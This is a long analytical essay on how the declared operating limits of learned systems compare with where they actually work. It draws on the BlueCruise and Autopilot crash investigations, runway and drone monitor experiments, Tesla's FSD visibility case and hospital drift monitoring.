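The model is 95 percent accurate inside the limits and 60 percent accurate outside them, so the limits separate better cases from worse ones. Keeping to them cuts failures from 1,200 to 400, but it also excludes 1,200 cases the model would have handled correctly.

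The 95 percent figure doesn't show how the 400 permitted failures are distributed across D. If they are spread evenly, rewording the conditions won't help, because excluding any 500 cases removes only about 25 failures along with about 475 successes. But if all 400 are in one subgroup of 500, the model is right on 20 percent of that subgroup and on all of the other 7,500 cases. A maker who could describe the subgroup could exclude it, which would remove every failure and only 100 successes.

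Finding the subgroup is the hard part. A random test of 160 permitted cases would include about ten cases from the subgroup and eight failures. The testers would measure the overall accuracy correctly but could easily miss what the eight failures had in common.

### The BlueCruise crashes

Sometimes the maker knows that a system can fail within its permitted limits. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes that killed three people in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night.

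Ford allowed hands-free driving only at speeds up to 80 mph, on highways that had entrance and exit ramps and appeared in the car's detailed maps. Lane markings had to be visible on both sides, and the driver had to watch the road. A second mode, which requires hands on the wheel, works on most roads with suitable markings and allows cruise speeds of up to 113 mph.

The system also had a limit that the owner's manual didn't mention. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, does not slow down for a stationary vehicle even if the sensors have detected it. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. The limit therefore doesn't apply to a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford, although a driver would consider that car stationary too.

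The manual did warn that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system. According to the manual, automatic emergency braking, a separate system, worked for moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, though somewhat less well in the dark. But Ford told the investigators that it would not expect emergency braking of this generation to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at high speed at night.

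The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, when a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V standing in the centre lane of Interstate 10 and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just avoided it by changing lanes. The Mach-E's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. It gave no warning in the last five seconds, although the driver was looking mostly at the screen, because a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The NTSB couldn't establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver had about four times the alcohol level at which Texas presumes a driver to be drunk.

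Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a second Mach-E hit a Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph. The Elantra's driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius, and both of them died. The Mach-E's driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of roughly twice the state's legal limit. She was probably also using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, which the monitoring camera couldn't distinguish from watching the road. The crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit. Hands-free mode was still available there because the narrowed lanes met Ford's minimum width. The car's sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking requires 5.

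Neither car braked or steered away. The speeds involved show how far the declared limits extended beyond the conditions in which anyone had published tests:

| Speed | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | Fastest US rating test of automatic braking for a stopped car when Ford built these vehicles |
| 50 mph | Fastest European test of the same kind |
| 65 mph | Speed above which the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles |
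| 72 and 75 mph | Speeds of the two crashes |
| 80 mph | Maximum for hands-free mode |
| 113 mph | Maximum for the mode with hands on the wheel |

The Mach-E had done well in the rating tests, but the fastest of them stopped 30 mph short of the hands-free maximum.

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It attributed that failure to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to alcohol. The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash. In Philadelphia, contributing factors included the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of BlueCruise with the feature that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit. Drivers could leave that feature off or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

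Ford chose the 65 mph cutoff to reduce false alarms. At long range, sensors are more likely to mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Because real stopped vehicles are rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs and bridges for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and its sensors mistake one in 1,000 of them for a vehicle. Even if it detects every stopped vehicle, it will brake for ten false alarms for each real one. Drivers have to supervise a Level 2 system anyway, so Ford could leave it to them to brake for real stopped vehicles.

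This is a good argument for the cutoff, but not for leaving it out of the manual or for allowing hands-free driving at 80 mph. Drivers can compensate for a gap only if they expect it, and everyday use leads them not to, because the car does slow for traffic it has detected moving. The NTSB says unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. The San Antonio driver knew BlueCruise well, but could not have learned about the cutoff from the manual. The investigators never found out how well the Philadelphia driver knew the system. Still, neither driver was paying attention to the road, so a warning in the manual might have made no difference.

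The restriction to mapped highways worked as Ford intended, and the NTSB praised it because the software enforces it without relying on the driver. Highways' clear markings and gentle curves make it easier for a car to stay in its lane, but traffic also moves fastest there. The restriction therefore suited the steering but allowed the speeds at which the car was worst at handling a stopped vehicle.

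### Failures that nobody has named

Ford's engineers chose the 65 mph cutoff, so the company could have published it. The maker of a learned model may not know where the model fails. Training favours any feature of the data that helps predict the right label, including features that merely tend to appear alongside the label. Researchers call reliance on such a feature a shortcut.

Suppose a hospital trains a program to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. If 80 percent of the training patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, the program can do well by recognising the tube. It might find 98 percent of the collapsed lungs with a drain and only 40 percent of those without. In a test with the same mix of patients, it would find

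0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 40 = 86.4 percent

of all collapsed lungs, which looks respectable. But the patients without a drain are the ones who still need a diagnosis.

These patients are a hidden subgroup, which means the test data don't identify them. A label such as "for adults with a chest X-ray" covers patients with and without drains, and the hospital can't compare their results unless someone has recorded which patients had one. Mitchell and colleagues had results by age and sex, so they could report that their smile detector did badly on older men. The same breakdown would not expose the X-ray program's shortcut unless drains were much more common in one of those groups.

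Checking whether an input is unfamiliar doesn't solve this problem either. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a safeguard by whether it discards the model's wrong predictions. The paper calls an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong, so a model's scope is the same as its competence region. In its experiments on standard data sets, a safeguard that was very good at spotting unfamiliar inputs could still give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training set often contains examples that the finished model gets wrong. The X-ray program, for instance, would have seen hundreds of patients without a drain during training.

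Model scope is a better target than familiarity, but a system can't observe it directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead proposes treating an input as in scope if the model's internal activity contains the meaningful features its final stage is known to rely on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even when the image looks like an ordinary runway approach and the output's confidence is high.

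This sets a limit in the model's terms instead of a pilot's, but someone still has to judge which of the model's features are meaningful. The X-ray program relies on chest drains, for example, and a check that accepted them as meaningful would allow the shortcut.

### Successes outside the limits

Written limits can also exclude many cases that a model handles well. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested image classifiers on a kind of picture left out of their training. In one test, a classifier trained on photographs, art and sketches had to identify the subjects of cartoons, all of which a limit based on the training data would exclude.

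The researchers instead gave each picture an incompetence score, such as its distance from the nearest training pictures in the classifier's internal representation. They accepted only pictures that scored at or below a threshold α, much as in the nearest-neighbour method for chemicals. They set α so that 95 percent of held-back pictures of the familiar kinds would pass. They call the accepted set a competence region, but it only estimates C, because the classifier can still be wrong about a picture with a low score.

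The 32 tests used nine classifiers and nine scores. In the collection that includes the cartoons, the nearest-neighbour score typically accepted 66 percent of the unfamiliar pictures, and the classifiers were as accurate on these as on pictures in familiar styles. A rule against unfamiliar styles would have rejected all of them.

The same score did less well on two other collections. In a collection of wildlife photographs, it accepted only 37 percent of the pictures from the unfamiliar source. Accuracy on the accepted pictures was 32 percentage points higher than on all the unfamiliar pictures, but 8 points below the familiar level. In a collection of everyday objects, it accepted 82 percent, and accuracy was 13 points below the familiar level. Müller and colleagues then tried to choose α so that accuracy would match the familiar level. With the best score, this worked in most tests, though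 it usually meant accepting far fewer pictures. In a few tests, accuracy was well below the target.

Models therefore often work on inputs that their written limits forbid, and software can identify and allow some of these cases. It isn't yet reliable enough to replace a written limit where errors are dangerous, because a threshold that works for cartoons may accept too many mistakes on wildlife.

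### One limit for several driving tasks

A single numerical limit can hide differences between tasks. In *When and How Severely* (June 2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that takes camera images and produces a planned path with a written explanation. They altered each of 1,996 real driving clips in eight ways, using visual noise, fog and changes in brightness, which gave 15,968 altered runs.

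They tested noise at levels of 10, 30, 50 and 70, and counted a level as safe if the average error of the planned path stayed within 15 percent of its value on the clean clips. The highest safe level for the whole collection was 50. They then calculated a separate limit for each task. To assess how serious the failures were, they took the runs in which an alteration had changed the model's explanation and sorted them into six bands by how far the path had moved. The last column of the table gives the share of these runs in the two most severe bands.

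| Task | Clips | Error on clean clips | Highest safe noise level | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right past an obstacle | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 13.6% |
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 8.8% |
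| Obeying a stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 11.8% |

Stop signals have a high noise limit, but a high share of the failures are severe. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights stand out even through a lot of noise, so the model seldom gets them wrong. When it does, it may go instead of stopping, which changes the path greatly. Lane keeping depends on finer detail and degrades sooner, but usually by small amounts. The researchers conclude that engineers should state two figures for each task, one for when the model starts to fail and one for how badly it fails.

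The evidence for different noise limits is weak. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the clips, the limit for stop signals came out at 70 only 56 percent of the time. Across all the clips with a named task, the error at noise level 70 was 5 millimetres over the allowed maximum (2.214 metres against 2.209), so the overall limit could easily have been 70 as well. The 15 percent rule also allows more added error on tasks that the model already does badly, with 37 centimetres at stop signals but only 20 in lane keeping. This may account for some of the apparent tolerance for noise at stop signals. The strictest limit, for nudging past an obstacle, is based on seven clips.

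More data supports the difference in severity. There were about 71 severe failures in 602 runs for stop signals and 13 in 450 for lane keeping. But the severity bands measure how far the path moved, and the researchers had no record of whether the car would have hit anything.

Stopping, passing and turning are human terms, so the study supports keeping written limits and making them more detailed, with figures that engineers measure for each task.

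### The case for cautious written limits

A defender of written limits can accept that the declared region D differs from the competence region C. On this view, the limits only have to be conservative, so that D lies mostly inside C, and testable, so that someone can check them. If failures still occur, the maker can tighten the limits.

Caution makes sense because a failure usually does more harm than a lost success. In the example of 10,000 cases, keeping to the limits prevented 800 failures and 1,200 successes. That is worthwhile if a failure is more than one and a half times as harmful as a lost success, which is easily true of a car crash. Rajendran and LeVine build the same caution into their estimate of competence by assuming that a model is incompetent on any unfamiliar input.

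Testers can also use written conditions to choose which cases to sample, such as drives on mapped highways below 80 mph. They would need to know the right answers before they could sample "inputs that the model gets right."

BlueCruise did not meet this standard. A track test at 70 mph with a stopped car ahead would have exposed the gap, and Ford could have described it in one sentence or capped hands-free driving at 65 mph. In April, NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. Even a 65 mph cap would have left some failures within the permitted speeds, because the car still has to recognise the stopped vehicle as a hazard. Such a cap also has a commercial cost, as Mercedes-Benz found with Drive Pilot.

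Hidden subgroups are a more serious problem for the defence. Tightening the limits lowers the failure rate only if the new wording excludes the cases where failures are concentrated. Even if the maker of the X-ray program restricted it to younger patients, one hospital and one type of machine, it might still miss most collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. Caution about one condition can also leave another danger in place. Applying the strictest noise limit to every driving task would make errors at stop signals rarer, but the remaining errors could be just as severe.

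To tighten a limit after a failure, the maker also has to learn of the failure. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. The data its cars sent back did not include whether the airbags had deployed. Ford had reported 35 Level 2 incidents to the US regulator by the end of 2025, and at most two of the reports appear to have started with data from the car. The module that should have stored the sensors' detections recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash.

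Fixing a widely known failure can take years. A new US standard will require emergency braking to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, but most new cars don't have to comply until September 2029. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard doesn't specify how much the car must slow. Braking at those speeds could still prevent many serious injuries. The NTSB estimates that a car traveling at 74 mph that started braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle would hit it at 39 mph, which would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

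A crash leaves wreckage and a police report, but if the X-ray program misses a collapsed lung, the patient may go home with a normal result. When another hospital later finds the error, its staff have no reason to tell the program's maker.

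## Whether a system can detect that it has left its limits

A maker who learns of failures only afterwards could still protect people if the system detected during use that it was outside its limits, then stopped or handed over to a person. Engineers call the component that detects this a runtime monitor. It only has to detect that an answer is unsafe to use, which should be easier than finding the right one. The main objection is that the available warning signs are imperfect, so a monitor strict enough to catch most failures may interrupt the system too often for anyone to want it.

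### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by whether they examine the declared conditions, an input's similarity to the training data, or the model's behaviour. They built one of each type for their program that finds the runway in a camera image during landing.

An ODD monitor compares current conditions with the declared ones. The runway program's ODD limits six measurements of the aircraft's approach. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path that slopes down at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and lies within 4 degrees of the centreline. It may roll or yaw by up to 10 degrees, and its nose must be between level and 8 degrees down. In service, the monitor would read these values from satellite positioning and motion sensors, without examining the image itself, and reject the image if any value was out of range. Engineers can verify such a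 monitor fairly easily because its rules are written down. But the ODD also requires clear daylight and no fog, and the team couldn't check either condition because the data set had no record of the weather.

An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. The team's version reduces each image to four numbers: its brightness, its colour saturation, its entropy (roughly, how varied its shades are) and how many edges it contains. Before the system enters service, engineers calculate these numbers for every training image, fit a curve to each number's distribution and mark off the extremes, such as the outermost 1 percent. In flight, the monitor rejects any image with at least one number in the extremes. This method therefore produces some false alarms. If the cut is 1 percent at each end and the four numbers are unrelated, the monitor will reject about 8 percent of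 images that are like the training ones.

A model-failure monitor examines the model while it processes the input or just afterwards. (Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring.) Their version uses the numbers that the network's last internal layer produces for each runway it detects. The engineers run the training images through the finished network, keep the numbers from correct detections only, and sort them into groups. Each group gets a box that extends from its lowest to its highest value. A new detection with numbers z₁, z₂ and so on passes if, for at least one box,

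lowestⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ highestⱼ for every j.

This method applies the chemists' range method to a network's internal numbers instead of a molecule's descriptors. It doesn't work when the network fails to detect the runway at all, because there is no detection to compare with the boxes. Other monitors of this kind use the model's confidence, disagreement among several models, or detections that appear and disappear from one video frame to the next.

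Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution detection" for detecting invalid inputs, an uncertain model and unsafe outputs, because a safety engineer wants to catch all three. Dario and colleagues use the term only for comparisons with the training data. If a monitor of the model's internal numbers raises an alarm, nobody can tell from that alone whether the input was unusual or the model processed an ordinary one incorrectly.

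### The runway experiment

The team trained a small, fast object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others during development. They kept all images of each runway in the same set because these images are so alike that splitting them between sets would have made the detector look better than it was. They then tested the detector and its monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways.

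A detection counted as correct only if the predicted rectangle matched the true one closely:

area of overlap / area covered by either rectangle ≥ 0.7.

By this strict standard, the detector made an error on about 20 percent of the images. The monitors had the following effects per 1,000 images:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
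| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Model-failure | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half the errors. Their combined gain was almost the sum of their three separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. They also conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

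The figures are weaker than this suggests. The ODD monitor rejected 205 images in every 1,000, and the detector was wrong on 46 of those, or 22 percent. Since the detector was wrong on 20 percent of all the images, rejecting images at random would have worked almost as well. The out-of-distribution monitor was also close to chance, with errors making up 21 percent of its rejections. Only the model-failure monitor clearly did better, at 38 percent. With all three running, the system accepted 592 images in every 1,000 and was still wrong on 105 of them, or 18 percent. A pilot would have lost two-fifths of the detector's results in return for a small improvement in the rest. The nearly additive gains don't prove much either, because three monitors that rejected images at random, independently of each other, would also catch mostly different errors.

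The out-of-distribution monitor was more useful when the team damaged the images by adding brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor could detect none of this because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. With the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 82 percent of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of those errors, while the model-failure monitor caught about one in 17. Dario and colleagues suggest that damage to an image also disturbs the internal numbers that a model-failure monitor depends on, so they recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first.

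The out-of-distribution monitor achieved this by rejecting every image with heavy noise, including those the detector got right. That is sensible if such noise is rare and the detector usually fails on it. In heavy fog, however, the detector still succeeded on 71 percent of images, and the monitor rejected 95 percent of them.

The monitor could also miss a serious problem. Moderate frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the detector's errors, to 39 percent, but the monitor rejected only 19 percent of the blurred images, the same share as for undamaged ones. Evidently the blur didn't change any of the four measurements enough to cause more rejections. A monitor of this kind can detect only changes that affect its chosen measurements, so its designers have to anticipate the forms that damage could take.

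### The DLR flight test

Checks of declared conditions worked much better in a flight test at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to keep an air taxi from landing on people. A camera points down at the landing site, and a neural network marks any people in the image. If there are any, the aircraft should abort the landing.

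In October 2022 the team flew a six-rotor drone over an airfield at Cochstedt in Germany, using the drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. They set the network's ODD from the available training data and their own judgement. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a mapped boundary. The reasons for these limits are largely physical. People take up fewer pixels when seen from higher up, speed blurs the image, and a tilted camera shows people from the side.

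Each limit needed its own source of data. Height was measured least directly. Satellite positioning gives altitude above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor had to subtract the terrain height, read from a stored map, to get height above the ground. A safety switch then treated the network's output as trustworthy only if the ODD monitor and a separate out-of-distribution monitor both signalled approval.

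The team deliberately broke at least one of the limits on six of the twelve flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They picked 587 of the 6,993 images at random and labelled the people in them by hand.

| | All flights | Flights within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| People the network found (recall) | 51% | 87% |
| Detections that were really people (precision) | 74% | 96% |

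The improvement is large, but it came from sorting images after the flights. The monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot, so it never caused the drone to abort a landing. Torens and colleagues also don't report how many correct detections the filter discarded, so there is no figure to compare with the last column of the runway table.

An ODD monitor can prevent errors only as well as its written limits allow. The drone and runway tests probably had different results more because of their limits than because of their monitors, which both compare sensor readings with fixed ranges. Height and camera angle strongly affected whether the drone's network could find a person, and the team tested it far outside the permitted values. In the runway test, the aircraft's position evidently had little effect on whether the detector succeeded.

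Even inside its ODD, the drone's network missed 13 percent of the people. Torens and colleagues note that an aircraft could hover for a few seconds and examine the scene several times. If the misses were independent, two images would reduce the miss rate to 0.13², or 1.7 percent. But a person who is hard to find in one image, perhaps because they are in shadow, will probably be hard to find in the next.

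On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure fell. Its highest value with the tape was 0.01 and its lowest without it was 0.1, so a simple threshold would have separated the two perfectly. Dario and colleagues based their out-of-distribution monitor on this work and used the same four measurements. In their monitor, these measurements did not detect moderate frosted blur, so success with one kind of blur doesn't guarantee success with another.

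EASA's guidance asks makers to write requirements for all three kinds of monitoring: checking the ODD, detecting out-of-distribution inputs and tracking the component's performance. It also calls for a fallback for when the learned component has to be shut out. Torens and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether the system may use the component again once conditions return to normal. If it may, control could switch rapidly back and forth near the boundary, but if not, one brief exit disables the component for the rest of the flight.

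### Rare exits and false alarms

Errors and exits were common in both tests but should be rare in ordinary use, so an alarm there is much less likely to be real.

Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of the minutes in which a car is outside its limits and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal minutes. If one minute in 1,000 is an exit, then 100,000 minutes of driving contain 100 exits and 99,900 normal minutes. The monitor raises 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

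95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for a screening test when few patients have the disease. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent, a tenth of its original level.

Whether 9 percent is good enough depends on what an alarm does. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile if an ignored exit is at least 10.5 times as harmful as a false alarm (999 divided by 95). A message that makes a driver look up for a second easily meets that standard, but hard braking on a motorway might not. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get about four false alarms a week and a real one only every two or three weeks, and could reasonably come to see the alarm as a nuisance.

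An engineer can reduce false alarms by having the monitor warn the driver only after alarms in two successive minutes. If those alarms were independent, this would cut false alarms from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, while the monitor would still catch about 90 percent of exits that lasted two minutes. In practice, whatever causes a false alarm, such as a low sun, often lasts for several minutes too. Waiting also delays the warning, which may then come too late for a driver approaching a fog bank.

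Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers plan how to respond to alarms before they deploy a system. The plan should specify what the system does immediately, how engineers assess the effect and how they correct the cause. Developers should also treat each alarm as possible evidence that the original argument for the system's safety no longer holds.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

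The largest public examination of a monitor's failures is a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that senses the road only with cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and to warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that software works.

NHTSA has changed its description of the alleged defect since it opened the case in October 2024. At that point, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described it as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. A document of the same title, dated 18 March 2026, describes it as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The 2026 document also upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and increased the number of vehicles covered from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

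NHTSA has counted nine crashes, one fatal, and is examining six more incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

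Tesla began developing an update to the software on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. Tesla apparently expected no difference in the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

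Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that the company requires FSD drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary. Tesla also says it has improved the cameras. In April 2025 it told investors that it had developed a method called direct photon counting. According to NHTSA's summary of the preliminary investigation, Tesla presented this method as eliminating the degradation caused by glare. If that is correct, the system would have less need to detect glare, because glare would no longer put it outside its limits.

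The argument about responsibility is right about the driver's formal role, but a driver can't tell what the cameras can see. A driver who sees the car ahead through light dust may assume that FSD has detected it too. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that it was up to them to intervene. Public statements may have added to the confusion. The letter quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post saying that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

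Nine crashes in a fleet of this size can't show how often the monitor fails. When a warning works, there is usually no crash to report, so the sample consists almost entirely of failures. The count may also be too low, because Tesla said limitations in its data kept it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the missing figures: how often the software correctly detected poor visibility, missed it, and raised a false alarm. It also asks for the miles driven with FSD in each month since July 2024.

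Several of the other questions concern the trade-off between failing to detect that the system has left its limits and raising false alarms. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real problems. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but it also makes drivers more likely to overlook a real one.

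The letter's questions also divide the warning time into stages: how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. A monitor that detects every exit can still fail if these intervals add up to more than the time available. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a car covers 90 metres in three seconds. The UN rules for Level 3 cars give the driver at least ten seconds to take over in most cases, but they don't apply to a Level 2 system in the United States.

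Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, but on 6 August NHTSA agreed to let it submit some of the answers later (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA does not appear to have ordered a recall or closed the case since then.

### Slow change in hospitals

The conditions around a medical device may change over months, rather than within seconds as when a car meets fog. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of such shifts in autonomous systems that have close parallels in a hospital. A camera may start producing blurred images, or one program may send temperatures in Celsius to another that expects Fahrenheit. The patients may also change, for example when a clinic starts serving a new neighbourhood.

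A monitor that examines one photograph at a time can easily miss a gradual change, because each photograph still looks normal. The clinic has to compare groups of photographs. Suppose 1 percent of its photographs used to be darker than a certain level. One dark photograph wouldn't be evidence of a change, but 30 in the next 1,000 would be strong evidence, because the clinic would expect about 10. The clinic can't tell from this comparison whether the program's answers have become worse.

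In its September 2025 request for comment on devices already in use, the FDA asked which measures hospitals and makers rely on, where their data come from, what prompts them to investigate further and how they respond when performance declines. It also asked how clinicians' use of a device affects its results. The request created no new duties for hospitals or makers.

Accuracy is the obvious measure, but checking it requires the true diagnosis, which may arrive late or not at all. A patient flagged by IDx-DR should soon see a specialist, who can confirm or reject the result, but a patient with a negative result may wait until the next screening. The clinic therefore learns about missed disease much later than about false alarms.

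In the meantime, it can track the share of positive results, which needs no diagnosis. In IDx-DR's trial this share was 29 percent. Suppose it falls to 14 percent at a clinic with the same kind of patients. Fewer of the clinic's patients may now have the disease, or a camera fault slight enough to pass the program's quality check may be making the program miss most cases. The figures below are calculated from the trial's sensitivity and specificity, with either the proportion of diseased patients or the sensitivity lowered to produce the same fall.

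| | As in the trial | Fewer patients with the disease | Camera fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 24% | 5% | 24% |
| Diseased patients the program catches | 87% | 87% | 27% |
| Positive results | 29% | 14% | 14% |
| Positive results that are correct | 73% | 30% | 44% |
| Missed cases per 100 negative results | 4 | 1 | 21 |

The share of positive results doesn't show whether a change is harmless or dangerous. The specialists' findings on flagged patients aren't enough to tell either, because the share of positives that are correct falls in both cases, and falls further in the harmless one. The difference is clearest among patients with negative results, whom nobody would normally re-examine for months.

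The clinic can get that information sooner by immediately sending a random sample of those patients to a specialist. Among 100 of them, the specialist would find about one missed case if the disease had become rarer and about 21 if the camera was faulty. This uses 100 specialist appointments, nearly all for patients who are healthy or were due for screening later anyway. A clinic that bought the program because it had too few specialists may struggle to arrange these appointments.

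## Whether users stay within stated limits: the Tesla Autopilot record

A car with satellite positioning and a digital map can identify the type of road it is on, so its maker can easily prevent a driving system from starting on roads it isn't intended for. Tesla didn't do this with Autopilot, its Level 2 system for steering and speed control. The owner's manual described the roads Autopilot was intended for, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Federal investigators, a jury and a state regulator have since examined what happened, which makes Autopilot the best-documented case of how people treat a written limit.

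Tesla maintained that the driver of a Level 2 car decides where to use the system. The NTSB, which can investigate crashes but can't regulate carmakers, held that the car should prevent drivers from using the system outside the conditions it was designed for.

### The manual and the software

The manual for a 2015 Tesla Model S stated Autopilot's limits in several slightly different ways, as NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) shows. One warning restricted the steering function, Autosteer, to "highways and limited-access roads" and to fully attentive drivers. Another passage described suitable roads as freeways and highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". The manual recommended the cruise control mainly for dry, straight roads and warned against using it on city streets or near cyclists and pedestrians.

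The NTSB calls such instructions soft constraints, as opposed to the hard constraints the software imposes. The software required a fastened seat belt and, for Autosteer, visible lane markings. It also classified roads by type, but used the classification only to cap the speed.

| Road | In the manual | In the software in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway with ramps | Intended | Up to 90 mph |
| Divided road with junctions | A "highway", but without ramps | "Preferred"; up to 90 mph |
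| Undivided road with junctions | Possibly a "highway", but without ramps | "Non-preferred"; up to 5 mph over the speed limit |
| Road where the car can't detect the speed limit | Not mentioned | Cruise speed of up to 45 mph |

The software classed any road with a central divider as preferred, but the stricter passage in the manual required ramps. A divider helps prevent head-on collisions, but it usually has gaps where vehicles can turn across the road.

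Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, pointed out that a driver could reasonably take the word "highway" to include a divided road with junctions. He also doubted a clearer manual would have helped much, since few owners read it. Those who do may forget the limits, or test how far they can push a car that impresses them.

### Road type in three fatal crashes

The NTSB investigated three fatal crashes that involved Autopilot between 2016 and 2019. It published its findings on the later two in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

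| Crash | Road | What the car hit | Speed | Access only by ramps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | US-27A, divided, with junctions | A lorry turning across the road | 74 mph | No |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | US-101, at an interchange | The end of a concrete barrier | 71 mph | Yes |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | US 441, with junctions and driveways | A lorry crossing from a private driveway | 69 mph | No |

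Road type mattered at Williston because Tesla hadn't designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic. None of the companies NHTSA contacted had designed its automatic braking, up to the 2016 model year, to stop for a vehicle crossing the car's path. On a road with ramps, crossing traffic passes over or under, so following the restriction in the manual would have kept Autopilot away from a danger it couldn't handle.

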